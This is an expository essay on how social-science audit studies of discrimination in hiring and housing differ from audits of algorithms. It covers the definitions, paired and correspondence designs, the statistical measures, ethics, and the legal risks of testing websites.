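# Audit studies in the social sciences and audits of algorithms: how their purposes differ

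## Two older meanings of "audit" and the five questions now asked under that name

In an audit, someone independent of the work inspects an organisation's records, conduct or products and reports on them. The word has two established technical meanings. In accounting, and later in software engineering, an auditor checks whether something conforms to a standard. In the social sciences, an audit study is an experiment that measures discrimination: researchers present employers, landlords or sellers with applicants who differ in one trait, such as race, and compare the responses. Since the early 2010s, researchers, regulators and companies have also spoken of auditing algorithms, the procedures computers use to score job applicants, rank search results or choose which advertisement a person sees. This newer usage draws on both traditions but is much broader. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021),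 in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observe that people now commonly call any empirical investigation of an algorithm an audit, whatever its methods or research questions.

### The audit as a check and the audit as an experiment

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes the accountant's audit as a review of a business's statements, reports and records to verify that they accurately describe the activities behind them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit more generally as a systematic, independent evaluation based on evidence, usually meant to assess compliance with existing standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. Without such a standard, the auditor has nothing to compare the evidence with. Verma and colleagues also cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an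 active process of making things auditable", since the parties must first agree on what will count as acceptable knowledge.

Software engineers adopted this sense of the word. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) quotes a standard of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, which defines a software audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes" to the regulations, plans, specifications and procedures that apply to them. Its purpose is to find out whether people followed the right procedures and whether anyone tampered with the system. The paper's example is electronic voting, where security experts generally consider proper auditing necessary but not sufficient for a secure election. An audit of this type covers discrimination only if the standard mentions it. An employer with a plainly unfair written hiring policy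 could pass if the auditor's task was to confirm that staff followed the policy.

In the social sciences, by contrast, an audit is a kind of field experiment, which Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, defines as a randomised research design in a real setting instead of a laboratory or a survey. An audit study, in the usual sense, randomises one or more characteristics of real or hypothetical people, sends those people into the field and measures the effect on some outcome, such as an invitation to interview. For example, a researcher might answer real job advertisements with invented applications and randomly assign the name on each. Gaddis calls the study an in-person audit when trained assistants pose as applicants, and a correspondence audit when the applicants exist only on paper, online or on the telephone. Many of these studies are paired tests, in which the same employer or estate agent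 meets both members of a matched pair.

Researchers have used the method since the 1960s, early on to test for racial discrimination in housing, and Gaddis connects its rise with the American civil rights laws of that decade. Once discrimination was illegal and carried a stigma, employers who practised it had reason to hide it, and they tended to give the respectable answer in surveys. Hiring statistics alone cannot establish discrimination either. As the National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) explains, a racial disparity may reflect discrimination, personal choice or other factors, and separating them requires a causal inference. An audit study makes that inference by comparing how an employer treats two applicants who are alike in everything except race. If the treatment differs, Vecchione and colleagues reason, race must have influenced the decision.

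An accountant needs a standard and access to the books, while an experimenter needs a controlled comparison and usually does better if the employer suspects nothing. The two meanings are easily mixed, though. In one short passage, Kroll and colleagues present auditing as a way of probing a decision process from outside, cite an experiment on whether car dealers offered women and minorities worse prices, and then give the IEEE's definition of conformance.

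### Terms from discrimination law and software testing

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and audits of algorithms have adopted the distinction. Both kinds concern protected characteristics, which are traits such as race or sex that the law forbids employers to base certain decisions on. Disparate treatment means deciding differently about a person because of such a trait, as when a manager discards an application on seeing a woman's name. Disparate impact occurs when a rule does not mention the trait but produces worse outcomes for one group. The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test for certain jobs. According to FindLaw, the Court found that these requirements were unrelated to job performance and disproportionately excluded Black workers,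 and it held them discriminatory without proof that the company intended to discriminate.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the statute behind that case. In a letter, the EEOC (2000) tied disparate treatment to the employer's intent and added that an employer without such intent may still be liable for a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect. Intent is an awkward test to apply to software, and Kroll and colleagues ask how one would judge a program's intent at all. Vecchione and colleagues describe disparate treatment as decision making that takes race, sex or another forbidden variable into account, which is easier to apply to software. For disparate impact, the EEOC's guidance on selection tools treated the size of the negative effect as one stage of the analysis and whether the tool validly measures traits the job requires as another, so a gap between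 groups does not decide a case.

The remaining two terms come from software testing and describe what an auditor can see. With black-box access, she sees only inputs and outputs. For example, she sends applications to a hiring program and records the scores. White-box access, in its broad sense, lets her inspect the code, the training data or the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the system turns an input into an output. She could then read how many points a simple scoring program deducts for a gap in employment.

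Authors define white-box access differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "white-box" only for full access to the model itself, including the freedom to train it further, and classify source code, training data and documentation as "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as white-box but usually leaves out the training data. An auditor who reports white-box access may therefore never have seen the training data.

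An audit study of human employers has to be a black-box study, because researchers can't directly inspect how a personnel manager weighs each factor. Software allows such inspection, and Kroll and colleagues point out that anyone with white-box access can run every black-box test and also use knowledge of the program's internals to choose better ones. Even without that access, a program is easier to test than an employer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* contrasts a firm's human hiring with an AI system that an auditor can query repeatedly.

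### Five questions

Vecchione and colleagues sort algorithmic audits by what the auditor wants to know. Some audits test for discriminatory treatment, some test for violations of procedural regularity, some aim at transparency (where "auditing" often means something like reverse engineering), and some measure accuracy, either overall or for each group. Their paper discusses the comparison of outcomes between groups separately, as part of experimental control. Adding that comparison, and combining the two kinds of accuracy because both depend on knowing the right answer, gives five questions. Each applies to the same imaginary program, which scores job applicants and passes the best on to a recruiter.

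*Does the decision change when only the protected characteristic changes?* This question applies the method of the audit study to software. The result is bad if the program lowers an applicant's score when the auditor replaces a man's name with a woman's and changes nothing else in the application.

*Is one group selected less often?* The auditor studies the applicants without manipulating anything, including any differences in their schooling or experience. A bad result would be a program passing 40 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women, whatever the reason. Vecchione and colleagues judge that the vast majority of algorithmic audits concerned with discrimination measure this kind of disparate impact, since many algorithms in fields such as hiring do not receive race or sex as an input.

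*Is the system right, and equally right for everyone?* To answer this, the auditor must know which applicants were suitable. She can then calculate accuracy (the share of all judgements that were correct), precision (the share of applicants the program passed who were suitable) and recall (the share of suitable applicants whom it passed). Reporting these figures separately for each group is called disaggregated evaluation. The results would be bad if the program rejected many suitable applicants, or if it rejected suitable older applicants more often than suitable young ones. Vecchione and colleagues see the comparison between groups as resting on an intuition that people who are not entitled to the same outcome are still entitled to an equally accurate assessment. Social scientists have seldom pursued this question in audit studies, partly because they would have to know how well rejected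 applicants would have performed.

*Did everyone face the announced rule?* Kroll and colleagues use the term procedural regularity for decisions "made under an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". The employer fails this audit if it changed the pass mark after seeing who had applied, or waived it for a director's nephew. This question is the closest of the five to the accountant's audit and has the same limit, since a consistently applied rule may still be a bad one.

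*How does the system decide?* An auditor can try to work this out from the program's behaviour or from its parts. It is harder to say what counts as a bad result here, because describing how a system decides doesn't settle whether that is acceptable. Still, most people would be troubled to learn that the score depends heavily on an applicant's postcode, or that nobody outside the company can find out what it depends on.

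A program might do well on one of these questions and badly on another, so a reader learns little from being told only that someone has audited it. Vecchione and colleagues remark in passing that it is difficult to discuss the merits of different audits when their purpose is not specified.

### Sorting audits by the harm they look for

The five questions do not cover everything called an audit. Vecchione and colleagues also mention audits of political balance, which examine whether the content an algorithm selects favours one side. These audits compare news items or websites and involve no applicants, but *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a literature survey by Bandy (2021), shows that they are among the more common types.

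Bandy defined an algorithm audit as an empirical study that investigates a public algorithmic system "for potential problematic behavior". He screened more than 500 papers, kept 62 and sorted them by the behaviour they looked for. Twenty-nine studies, 18 of them on search engines, concerned distortion, where an algorithm presents media in a way that obscures an underlying reality. Another 21 concerned discrimination. Seven concerned misjudgement, meaning wrong predictions or classifications, and five concerned exploitation, such as inferring sensitive facts about people without their consent. The audits of political partisanship fall under distortion, and their findings were mixed. In one, Google searches for Republican candidates returned a higher proportion of negative articles than searches for Democrats, while another found virtually no difference between the parties in the partisanship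 of the sources.

The categories in this scheme do not match the five questions one to one. Bandy counts an algorithm as discriminatory if it "disparately treats or disparately impacts" people, so his discrimination category includes both controlled experiments and plain comparisons of outcomes. It also includes *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study that found commercial face-analysis software made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, although the study measured accuracy by group. His misjudgement category corresponds to the question about accuracy, but his exploitation category matches none of the five. Procedural regularity and reverse engineering have no categories of their own, though an algorithm that changes its output often and without good reason would count as distorting.

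Sorting the studies by harm also required judgment. When a second coder applied the first version of the scheme to twelve of the studies, agreement with Bandy was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two discussed their differences, revised the scheme and then agreed completely on another twelve. The counts are best read as the result of a workable convention for deciding each study's main focus.

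Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, kept the four categories and extended the count to 176 audits published through 2024. Distortion made up more than two-thirds of them in every year since 2018, and only 46 of the 176 examined a group attribute such as gender, race or age. This is partly because Urman and colleagues included only platforms that members of the public can use directly, which excludes police face recognition, for example. Even so, most work called "auditing" in this large part of the field has moved away from the social scientists' original subject.

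### Definitions in 2026

Recent papers do not agree on what "audit" means. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes auditing as the use of experimental methods to investigate possible discrimination while controlling for other factors, which is essentially an audit study. It then cites a framework from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, under which an audit evaluates an organisation's procedures, records and activities. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a paper on social media, describes an algorithmic audit as an assessment of negative effects on the rights and interests of the people concerned. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) uses a much broader definition that includes any independent assessment against "articulated expectations", whatever the method, if the aim is accountability.

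Some of these definitions exclude audits that others treat as typical. In the audits in *Beyond the Checkbox*, bots or human agents behave like users of a platform and record what it recommends. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems as third-party verification of those companies' safety and security claims, together with evaluation against relevant standards. The definition requires "deep, secure access to non-public information", which bots on a public website would not have.

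Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine how a company makes decisions about safety, including while a system is still in development. Kim and colleagues would call that assurance. They use "audit" to mean examining a system's outcomes, mostly after its release, to find what is wrong with it. Assurance also covers how the system is built, and it involves working with the builders to improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both, and say they deliberately chose the narrower sense because the word is associated with punishment and compliance.

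## Experiments on people: testing whether employers and landlords discriminate

To test whether an employer discriminates by race, researchers would ideally present the same applicant once as a white woman and once as a Black woman. Because that is impossible, audit studies use either two trained people who closely resemble each other or invented applications with randomly assigned names.

### The steps of a test

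In-person audits are the older kind. Oh and Yinger (2015) describe how they work in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* Researchers choose auditors who can pass for ordinary homeseekers and pair, say, a white auditor with a Black one. They pick an advertised home at random, usually from the main local newspaper, and assign both auditors an income and a household that would qualify them for it. The two contact the agent separately, in random order in most studies, and ask about the advertised home and others like it. Afterwards, each fills in a form alone, recording how many homes the agent mentioned and showed, the rent quoted and how helpful the agent was. The researchers then compare the forms.

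In in-person audits, the auditor's own appearance signals race. Researchers therefore can't assign race at random, and one auditor in a pair may be more likeable than the other. Training narrows such differences, but researchers must decide what to tell the auditors. Some have told them only that they were helping with a study of how agents market housing. In the national studies of 1989 and 2000, researchers explained the purpose, partly because trainees could see the racial make-up of the class and would have guessed it. The organisers in 2000 also wanted to prepare minority auditors for what might happen. In 1989, an agent had seen a Black auditor get out of the car, reacted visibly, then jumped into another car and driven off.

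Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, point out that auditors who know a study's purpose may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the expected result. Their study, which became the best-known correspondence study, avoided both difficulties by sending CVs instead of people. They took real CVs that job seekers in Boston and Chicago had posted online, removed the names and contact details, and adapted each CV for the other city by substituting local schools and employers. They sorted the CVs into a stronger and a weaker pool and gave the stronger ones a few extras, such as an honour or a computer skill.

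To choose names, Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for those far more common among babies of one race than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they associated with it. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not see them as Black names, though both were distinctively Black in the birth records.

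Between July 2001 and May 2002, the two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They sent most employers four CVs, two strong and two weak, and randomly chose one of each quality to carry a Black-sounding name. They collected replies by voicemail and counted an invitation to interview as a callback. Because they sent the same CV sometimes under a white-sounding name and sometimes under a Black-sounding one, the two groups were similar on average in everything except the name across the 4,870 CVs.

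### Net and gross measures

The arithmetic of a paired test is short. Take *n* pairs, each with one white and one Black applicant. In *a* of them both applicants succeed, in *b* only the white applicant does, in *c* only the Black applicant does, and in the rest neither does. The white success rate is (*a* + *b*)/*n* and the Black success rate is (*a* + *c*)/*n*. When one subtracts the second from the first, *a* drops out and leaves

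(*b* − *c*)/*n*.

Researchers call this the net measure. The gross measure is *b*/*n*, the share of all pairs in which the white applicant did better.

Both the gross and the net measure can mislead. Suppose an employer calls back one applicant in four at random, regardless of race. Only the white applicant will get a callback in 1/4 × 3/4 of the pairs, or about 19 per cent, and only the Black applicant will in another 19 per cent. The gross measure is then 19 per cent although there is no discrimination, while the net measure is correctly zero. But if some landlords always turn away Black applicants and an equal number always turn away white ones, the net measure is also zero, although all these landlords discriminate. Oh and Yinger therefore treat the net measure as a lower bound on systematic discrimination in favour of white homeseekers, and warn that the gross measure may overstate it.

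The choice of measure greatly affects the reported level of discrimination. In the national housing tests of 2012, agents treated the white renter better in 28.4 per cent of tests and the Black renter better in 19.6 per cent, a net difference of 8.8 percentage points. The next table gives Oh and Yinger's results for Black and white renters in all four national studies, in per cent.

| Year | Only white renter told the advertised home was available (gross) | Net | White renter inspected more homes (gross) | Net |
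|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 30 | 19 | 27 | 6 |
| 1989 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 19 |
| 2000 | 12 | 4 | 23 | 7 |
| 2012 | 5 | 0 | 18 | 3 |

On either measure, the bluntest form of discrimination, denying that the home was available, had largely disappeared by 2012. The 1977 figures are only roughly comparable with the others, because auditors that year asked about a type of home rather than a particular one. In that year's rental tests, the Black auditor also always went first, so if someone rented a flat between the two visits, the test recorded worse treatment of the white auditor. Later studies randomised the order.

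Bertrand and Mullainathan also counted their results by advertisement. Of 1,323 employers, 111 called back more white-named than Black-named applicants, and 46 did the reverse. The gross measure is 111/1,323, or 8.4 per cent, and the net measure is (111 − 46)/1,323, or 4.9 per cent. The standard error of the net measure is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, where *b* and *c* are the two counts and *n* is the number of employers. This is about 0.9 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

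The remaining 88 per cent of employers treated the two groups equally, but most of them, 1,103, called back none of the four applicants, which doesn't show how they would have treated a candidate they liked. Among the 220 employers who called somebody back, half favoured the white names and about a fifth favoured the Black names.

Applications with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45 per cent. An applicant with a white-sounding name had to send about ten CVs for each callback, and one with a Black-sounding name about fifteen. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that a white-sounding name raised the chance of a callback as much as eight more years of experience would. The gap was similar across occupations and industries, and it was no smaller among federal contractors or employers that advertised equal opportunity.

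White-sounding names had a callback rate of 9.65 per cent, and Black-sounding names had a rate of 6.45 per cent. White-sounding names therefore received 50 per cent more callbacks, which means Black-sounding names received a third fewer. People often misstate this main result. Vecchione and colleagues, for example, write that Black applicants were about 50 per cent less likely to get a callback, which would put their rate at 4.8 per cent.

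### Persuasion, enforcement and measurement

Audit studies have served several purposes even within social science. Frances Cherry and Marc Bendick trace the early ones in a chapter of the volume Gaddis edited. In the late 1940s and 1950s, hundreds of American civic, religious and educational groups were trying to improve race relations. Most had no legal powers, and often no statute banned discrimination, so they relied on persuasion. Information about discrimination was often their main resource. Researchers at Fisk University helped towns survey their own race relations. Residents collected the data and the researchers analysed them, as in a two-year study of Burlington, Iowa, that began in 1949. The Commission on Community Interrelations, which the psychologist Kurt Lewin founded for the American Jewish Congress, went further and wanted citizens to take part in every phase of an investigation.

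Paired tests of housing grew out of such partnerships in the 1950s, according to Oh and Yinger. Taking part was itself a major aim for these groups. Vecchione and colleagues describe a belief at the time that people are more likely to trust and act on findings they have gathered themselves. Some groups later met the landlords or employers they had tested to discuss the results.

Fair housing laws in the 1960s and 1970s gave testers a second purpose, catching people who broke the law. An enforcement test targets a particular landlord, whereas researchers want a random sample of advertisements. The organisers of an enforcement test usually give the minority auditor slightly better qualifications than the white partner, so that the landlord has less of an excuse for unequal treatment. They may also send a third auditor, which researchers rarely do because of the expense.

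In 1977, the federal government began using tests for a third purpose, to measure how common discrimination was in the country's cities. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sponsored 3,264 tests in 40 metropolitan areas that year, and repeated the exercise in 1989, 2000 and 2012. Oh and Yinger say testing also provided influential support for the Fair Housing Amendments Act of 1988.

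Estimating prevalence has since become the dominant academic use. Vecchione and colleagues give several reasons: community partnerships took a lot of work and did little for a university career, journals came to expect more statistical rigour, and by the 2000s many applications had moved online. Correspondence studies suited these conditions because a few researchers could reach thousands of employers and control every word the employers read. Cherry and Bendick think something was lost, since an invented applicant cannot describe what it is like to be told that a flat has just been taken.

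### Paired designs, unpaired designs and the problem of naming anyone

The change of purpose also means that many recent audit studies cannot show whether a particular employer discriminated, because they do not use paired tests. In an unpaired design, the researcher sends each employer only one application, randomly assigned a white or Black name, and compares the average responses to the two groups of applications. An unpaired study is harder to detect because no employer receives two suspiciously similar applications.

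Paired and unpaired designs also differ in precision. With *n* pairs, the variance of the estimated gap is (V₁ + V₂ − 2C)/*n*, where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the responses to white and Black applicants and C is the covariance between them. If *n* employers see only a white applicant and another *n* see only a Black one, the covariance term is zero. Pairing therefore improves precision when C is positive, for example when an employer short of staff calls every applicant. Oh and Yinger have this case in mind when they say that unpaired designs give larger standard errors for a given sample. But an employer with a single interview slot may reject one applicant because it has chosen the other. C is then negative and the unpaired design is more precise, which fits Vecchione and colleagues' remark that unpaired designs can sometimes be more powerful.

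An unpaired study that approaches each employer only once cannot identify which employers discriminated, and it yields no gross measure. Cherry and Bendick call the result "villainy without villains", since the researcher documents a wrong but can attribute it only to the market as a whole. Pairing alone does not fully solve this problem, because a firm that calls Emily and ignores Lakisha on one occasion may have done so by chance, as the arithmetic of the gross measure shows. Researchers have to test a particular firm many times before they can accuse it of discriminating.

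Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 job applications to 108 of the largest American companies between 2019 and 2021. They aimed to sample 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and to send each job four pairs of applications spaced a day or two apart. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They recorded whether the company tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.

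Companies contacted about 25 per cent of the white-named applicants and 23 per cent of the Black-named ones. The estimated gap of 2.1 percentage points is 9 per cent of the Black rate, a much smaller proportion than in the 2004 study. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may be less biased. They also note that their applicants were contacted often overall, which makes a gap of similar size in points proportionally smaller. The two studies covered different employers and jobs, so comparing them gives poor evidence that American hiring as a whole became fairer over that period.

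The gaps also varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of all the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women. Only repeated tests of each firm revealed this pattern, which a net measure cannot detect.

Kline and colleagues then asked which companies they could confidently identify as discriminating. Some of the 108 firms would show a gap by chance, so they set a threshold to keep the expected share of wrongly identified companies at or below 5 per cent. Twenty-three companies met it, of which about one, on average, would be wrongly identified. The 2022 paper did not name the companies.

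*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) names 97 companies and grades each one. Its grading rule treats ranking two firms in the wrong order as four times as bad as ranking them in the right order is good. If *p* is the probability that firm A discriminates more than firm B, ranking A as worse has an expected value of *p*/4 − (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.8. Firms whose order is less certain than that tend to share a grade.

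This cautious rule produced three grades. Two car-related companies, Genuine Parts (Napa Auto) and AutoNation, received the worst, with an estimated average gap of 24 per cent in favour of white names. Fourteen companies received the best, with an average gap of 3 per cent. Kline and colleagues expect the grades to put only 3.9 per cent of pairs of firms in the wrong order, but the rate is this low because most firms share the middle grade.

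A second version of the report card also uses the record of each firm's industry and puts nine firms in the worst grade. One is Disney, whose sampled jobs were mostly in shops. Disney's responses to the applications slightly favored Black names (with a very large margin of error), but the poor record of other retailers lowered its grade. Kline and colleagues defend the method as more accurate on average but concede that it may misjudge a firm that is unlike its industry. A reader interested in one company would do better to look at that company's own estimate and margin of error before the grade.

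They also state that the grades are not a finding that any company broke the law. They suggest that regulators could use the grades to choose which companies to investigate, and that publicity may change corporate behaviour faster than enforcement. In that respect, the most statistically elaborate audit study discussed here returns to the aim of the community groups of the 1940s.

### What a gap in responses proves

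James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in the early 1990s that traits researchers had not matched could bias an in-person test in an unknown direction. John Yinger thought this unlikely. Oh and Yinger report that adjusting for the auditors' actual income and education changed the results of the 2000 housing tests little, though this does not rule out bias from other traits.

Random assignment of names removes that difficulty but not a subtler one that Heckman and Siegelman also raised. If employers think hidden qualities vary more in one group than in another, the measured gap can depend on how good the researcher makes the CVs. Suppose an applicant's CV falls one unit short of the employer's standard, and hidden qualities might make up the difference. The employer thinks that white and Black applicants have the same hidden quality on average, but that it varies more among white applicants,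 with a standard deviation of 1 against 0.8. If hidden quality is normally distributed, the white applicant has about a 16 per cent chance of meeting the standard and the Black applicant about 11 per cent. If callbacks follow those chances, the researcher records a five-point gap, although the employer neither dislikes Black applicants nor thinks them worse on average. If the CVs are instead one unit above the standard, the chances become 84 and 89 per cent and the gap reverses.

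Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, warn that this bias may have led the whole experimental literature, more than 80 studies in 23 countries since 2000, to overstate discrimination. David Neumark's correction requires CVs that differ in quality. In his statistical model, an extra qualification moves an applicant along the normal curve by its value divided by the standard deviation for that applicant's group. If the qualification is worth the same in both groups but affects callbacks more in one, the standard deviations must differ. The analyst can then estimate the ratio of the standard deviations and separate its effect from the rest of the callback gap.

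In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, stronger CVs raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black-sounding ones. By Neumark's logic, employers thought that hidden quality varied more among Black applicants. When few applicants reach the standard, wider variation should help a group, so the raw gap would understate discrimination. But Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest more simply that busy recruiters may stop reading when they reach a Black-sounding name. If so, Neumark's correction rests on the false assumption that qualifications count equally for both groups.

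This matters a good deal to an economist who wants to separate prejudice from beliefs about productivity, but less to a regulator. An employer who passes over Black applicants because of a belief about how much their productivity varies has still treated them differently because of race. Kline and colleagues say they are measuring disparate treatment "however motivated".

A name may also signal something other than race. Employers might assume, for example, that an applicant named Latoya comes from a poor family. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this with birth records that gave the mother's education for each name. If class were driving the result, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each race, but the correlations were slightly negative. With only about nine names in each group, though, the test could have missed a real effect. Kline and colleagues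 used 76 first names and far more applications, and also found no significant differences among names of the same race and sex. This is better evidence that employers were responding mainly to race and sex, though class could still matter if employers assume much the same class background for every Black-sounding name.

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the reasoning behind such checks. As Vecchione and colleagues summarise their argument, an experimenter cannot change a person's race or sex and leave the rest of the person as it was. Being Black in America affects where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them, and these facts are part of what the category means. A researcher who holds them all constant and changes only a name has therefore not compared a white applicant with the same applicant made Black. On this view, it is also unclear whether researchers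 should try to remove class associations from the names, since employers' assumptions about class may be part of how they see race.

The best reply accepts much of this objection but narrows the claim. Kline and colleagues say that their experiment manipulates employers' *perceptions* of race. They need only show that employers responded differently to equivalent CVs depending on the name at the top, and that race is what the names conveyed. This doesn't require supposing that a person's race could change while everything else about them stayed the same. Under American law, an employer who acts on perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment.

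This answer seems sufficient for the question an audit study is designed to address, but it does not support the larger claim that the callback gap measures every disadvantage a job seeker faces because of race. Because matched CVs give the Black and white applicants the same schooling and work history, the gap excludes any effect of earlier discrimination on those qualifications. Researchers also have to decide which facts to hold constant, and that is partly a judgement about which differences an employer may fairly consider.

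Most studies also observe only one step of the process. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that they could not translate callbacks into jobs or wages, and that newspaper advertisements are only one route to work. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis by Lincoln Quillian and others of more than 100 audit studies of hiring. Only 13 of those studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, and they showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. Correspondence studies also miss jobs that people get through friends and many manual jobs that they apply for in person.

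How much discrimination researchers find can depend on which step they measure. In the 2012 housing tests, Black and white renters were about equally likely to get an appointment, and the difference of 0.4 percentage points was not statistically significant. But once they met the agent, the white renter heard about more available homes than the Black renter in a net 9 per cent of tests.

### Deceiving people who have not agreed to take part

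An audit study would not work if the researcher asked permission first, because an employer who expects an audit can avoid discriminating until it ends. Researchers therefore deceive people who have not consented and seldom benefit. According to the encyclopaedia article *Audit study*, the usual ethical test is to weigh the potential harm to these people against the benefit of a reliable measure of discrimination.

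The harm to each employer is usually small, but it adds up. At the callback rates they report, Bertrand and Mullainathan's applications drew about 390 invitations to fictitious applicants, and those of Kline and colleagues drew roughly 20,000 attempts at contact. An in-person test does more harm, because the tester takes up an interview and may displace a genuine candidate. Vecchione and colleagues note that this is one reason researchers study only the early stages of hiring, a scope that critics consider too narrow. Testers can suffer as well. Many minority auditors in the 1989 housing study came back upset and angry at how agents had treated them.

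Researchers justify these burdens by pointing out that discrimination in hiring and housing does serious damage and that they have no other way to establish it, since surveys and hiring statistics cannot. *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary*, by Gaddis, Crabtree and nine co-authors, defends the method on the ground that our understanding of discrimination would be poorer without it. The same defence would not cover a study of whether recruiters prefer one typeface to another, even though each fake application would waste just as much of their time.

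Naming companies gives the public useful information, but a firm that never agreed to the experiment may lose customers over a grade that depends partly on its competitors' conduct. The report card's expected error rates therefore matter ethically as well as statistically. Unlike an experiment on employers, an audit that swaps the names on applications to a language model doesn't deceive recruiters or take interviews from real applicants.

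## Experiments on software: testing whether an algorithm responds to race or sex

By the early 2010s, websites determined which flats, jobs and prices people saw, and outsiders could seldom tell how. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed testing these platforms much as earlier researchers had tested landlords and employers. Their concerns extended beyond race and sex, and their opening example is SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, which often listed the company's own flights ahead of shorter and cheaper ones. They also admitted that some of their proposals stretched the meaning of "audit".

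### Five designs

The proposal describes five ways to audit a platform. A design is an experiment in the audit-study sense only if the researcher changes something and assigns the change at random.

| Design | What the researcher does | Is it an experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtains the program's code and examines it | No |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks ordinary users what the platform showed them, or collects it with their agreement | No |
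| Scraping audit | Sends many automated requests and records the replies | No, as Sandvig and colleagues describe it |
| Sock puppet audit | Has programs pose as users with different traits | Yes |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to act as testers | Yes, if she assigns their roles at random |

In a user audit, poorer users might report worse search results, but they may also have typed different searches. A scraping audit can show what a site contains, but not what would change if the user were someone else. Sandvig and colleagues gave the example of a journalist who requested page after page from Netflix and counted 76,897 categories of film. They doubted that code audits would work, because companies rarely disclose their code and reading it may not reveal how it treats people.

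A sock puppet is a fake user that a researcher controls. The researcher might create a hundred, randomly give half of them a woman's profile, and have them all run the same searches. This amounts to an audit study with programs in place of actors. A crowdsourced audit uses human testers. Sandvig and colleagues suggest paying people around the world to run the same search, but this would not be an experiment because it compares locations without randomising them.

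### From a market to a named system

Audits of landlords in the 1970s estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. Sandvig and colleagues expected an audit of an algorithm to target one named platform, because each platform needs its own testing software and a few companies dominate these markets. In some countries Google handled as many as 98 per cent of searches, so a study of "all search engines" would effectively be a study of Google. The researchers compared such audits to investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry and predicted organised opposition from the companies.

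A researcher who tests a thousand landlords samples decision makers and can generalise to the market. If she sends a thousand queries to one program, she samples inputs, and her estimate applies to that program, on that kind of input, at that time. But she can more easily say who is responsible, because in an afternoon she can test one program with as many applications as Kline and colleagues sent to each company.

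### The legal risk to outside testers

Researchers who tested a website without permission risked breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which testers of landlords had not had to consider. The Act, the main American statute against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In 2014 it was unclear whether a website's terms of service set the limits of that authorisation. Sock puppet audits usually involve automated downloading and false account details, which such terms commonly forbid. One of Sandvig's co-authors had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. The group preferred crowdsourcing largely for this reason, since a person paid to use a website seemed unlikely to break the Act. They thought it misguided that the law gave more protection to a company's processor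 time than to the time researchers had taken from honest landlords.

In 2016 Sandvig and several others sued the government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The last remaining plaintiffs, computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to post fictitious job seekers and jobs on hiring websites, label them as fake, and check whether race, sex or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. The planned research was therefore legal under the CFAA, so the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research.

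ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) points out that the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and DisputeSoft, a litigation consultancy, notes that website owners can still bring civil suits to enforce their terms.

Higher courts have since read the Act narrowly too. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which brought Sandvig's case, says in its *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing* that the Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* makes clear that breaking terms of service is not enough by itself to create liability under the Act. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Act probably does not bar scraping public web pages against the owner's wishes, as Crocker (2022) reports in *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn't a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares*.

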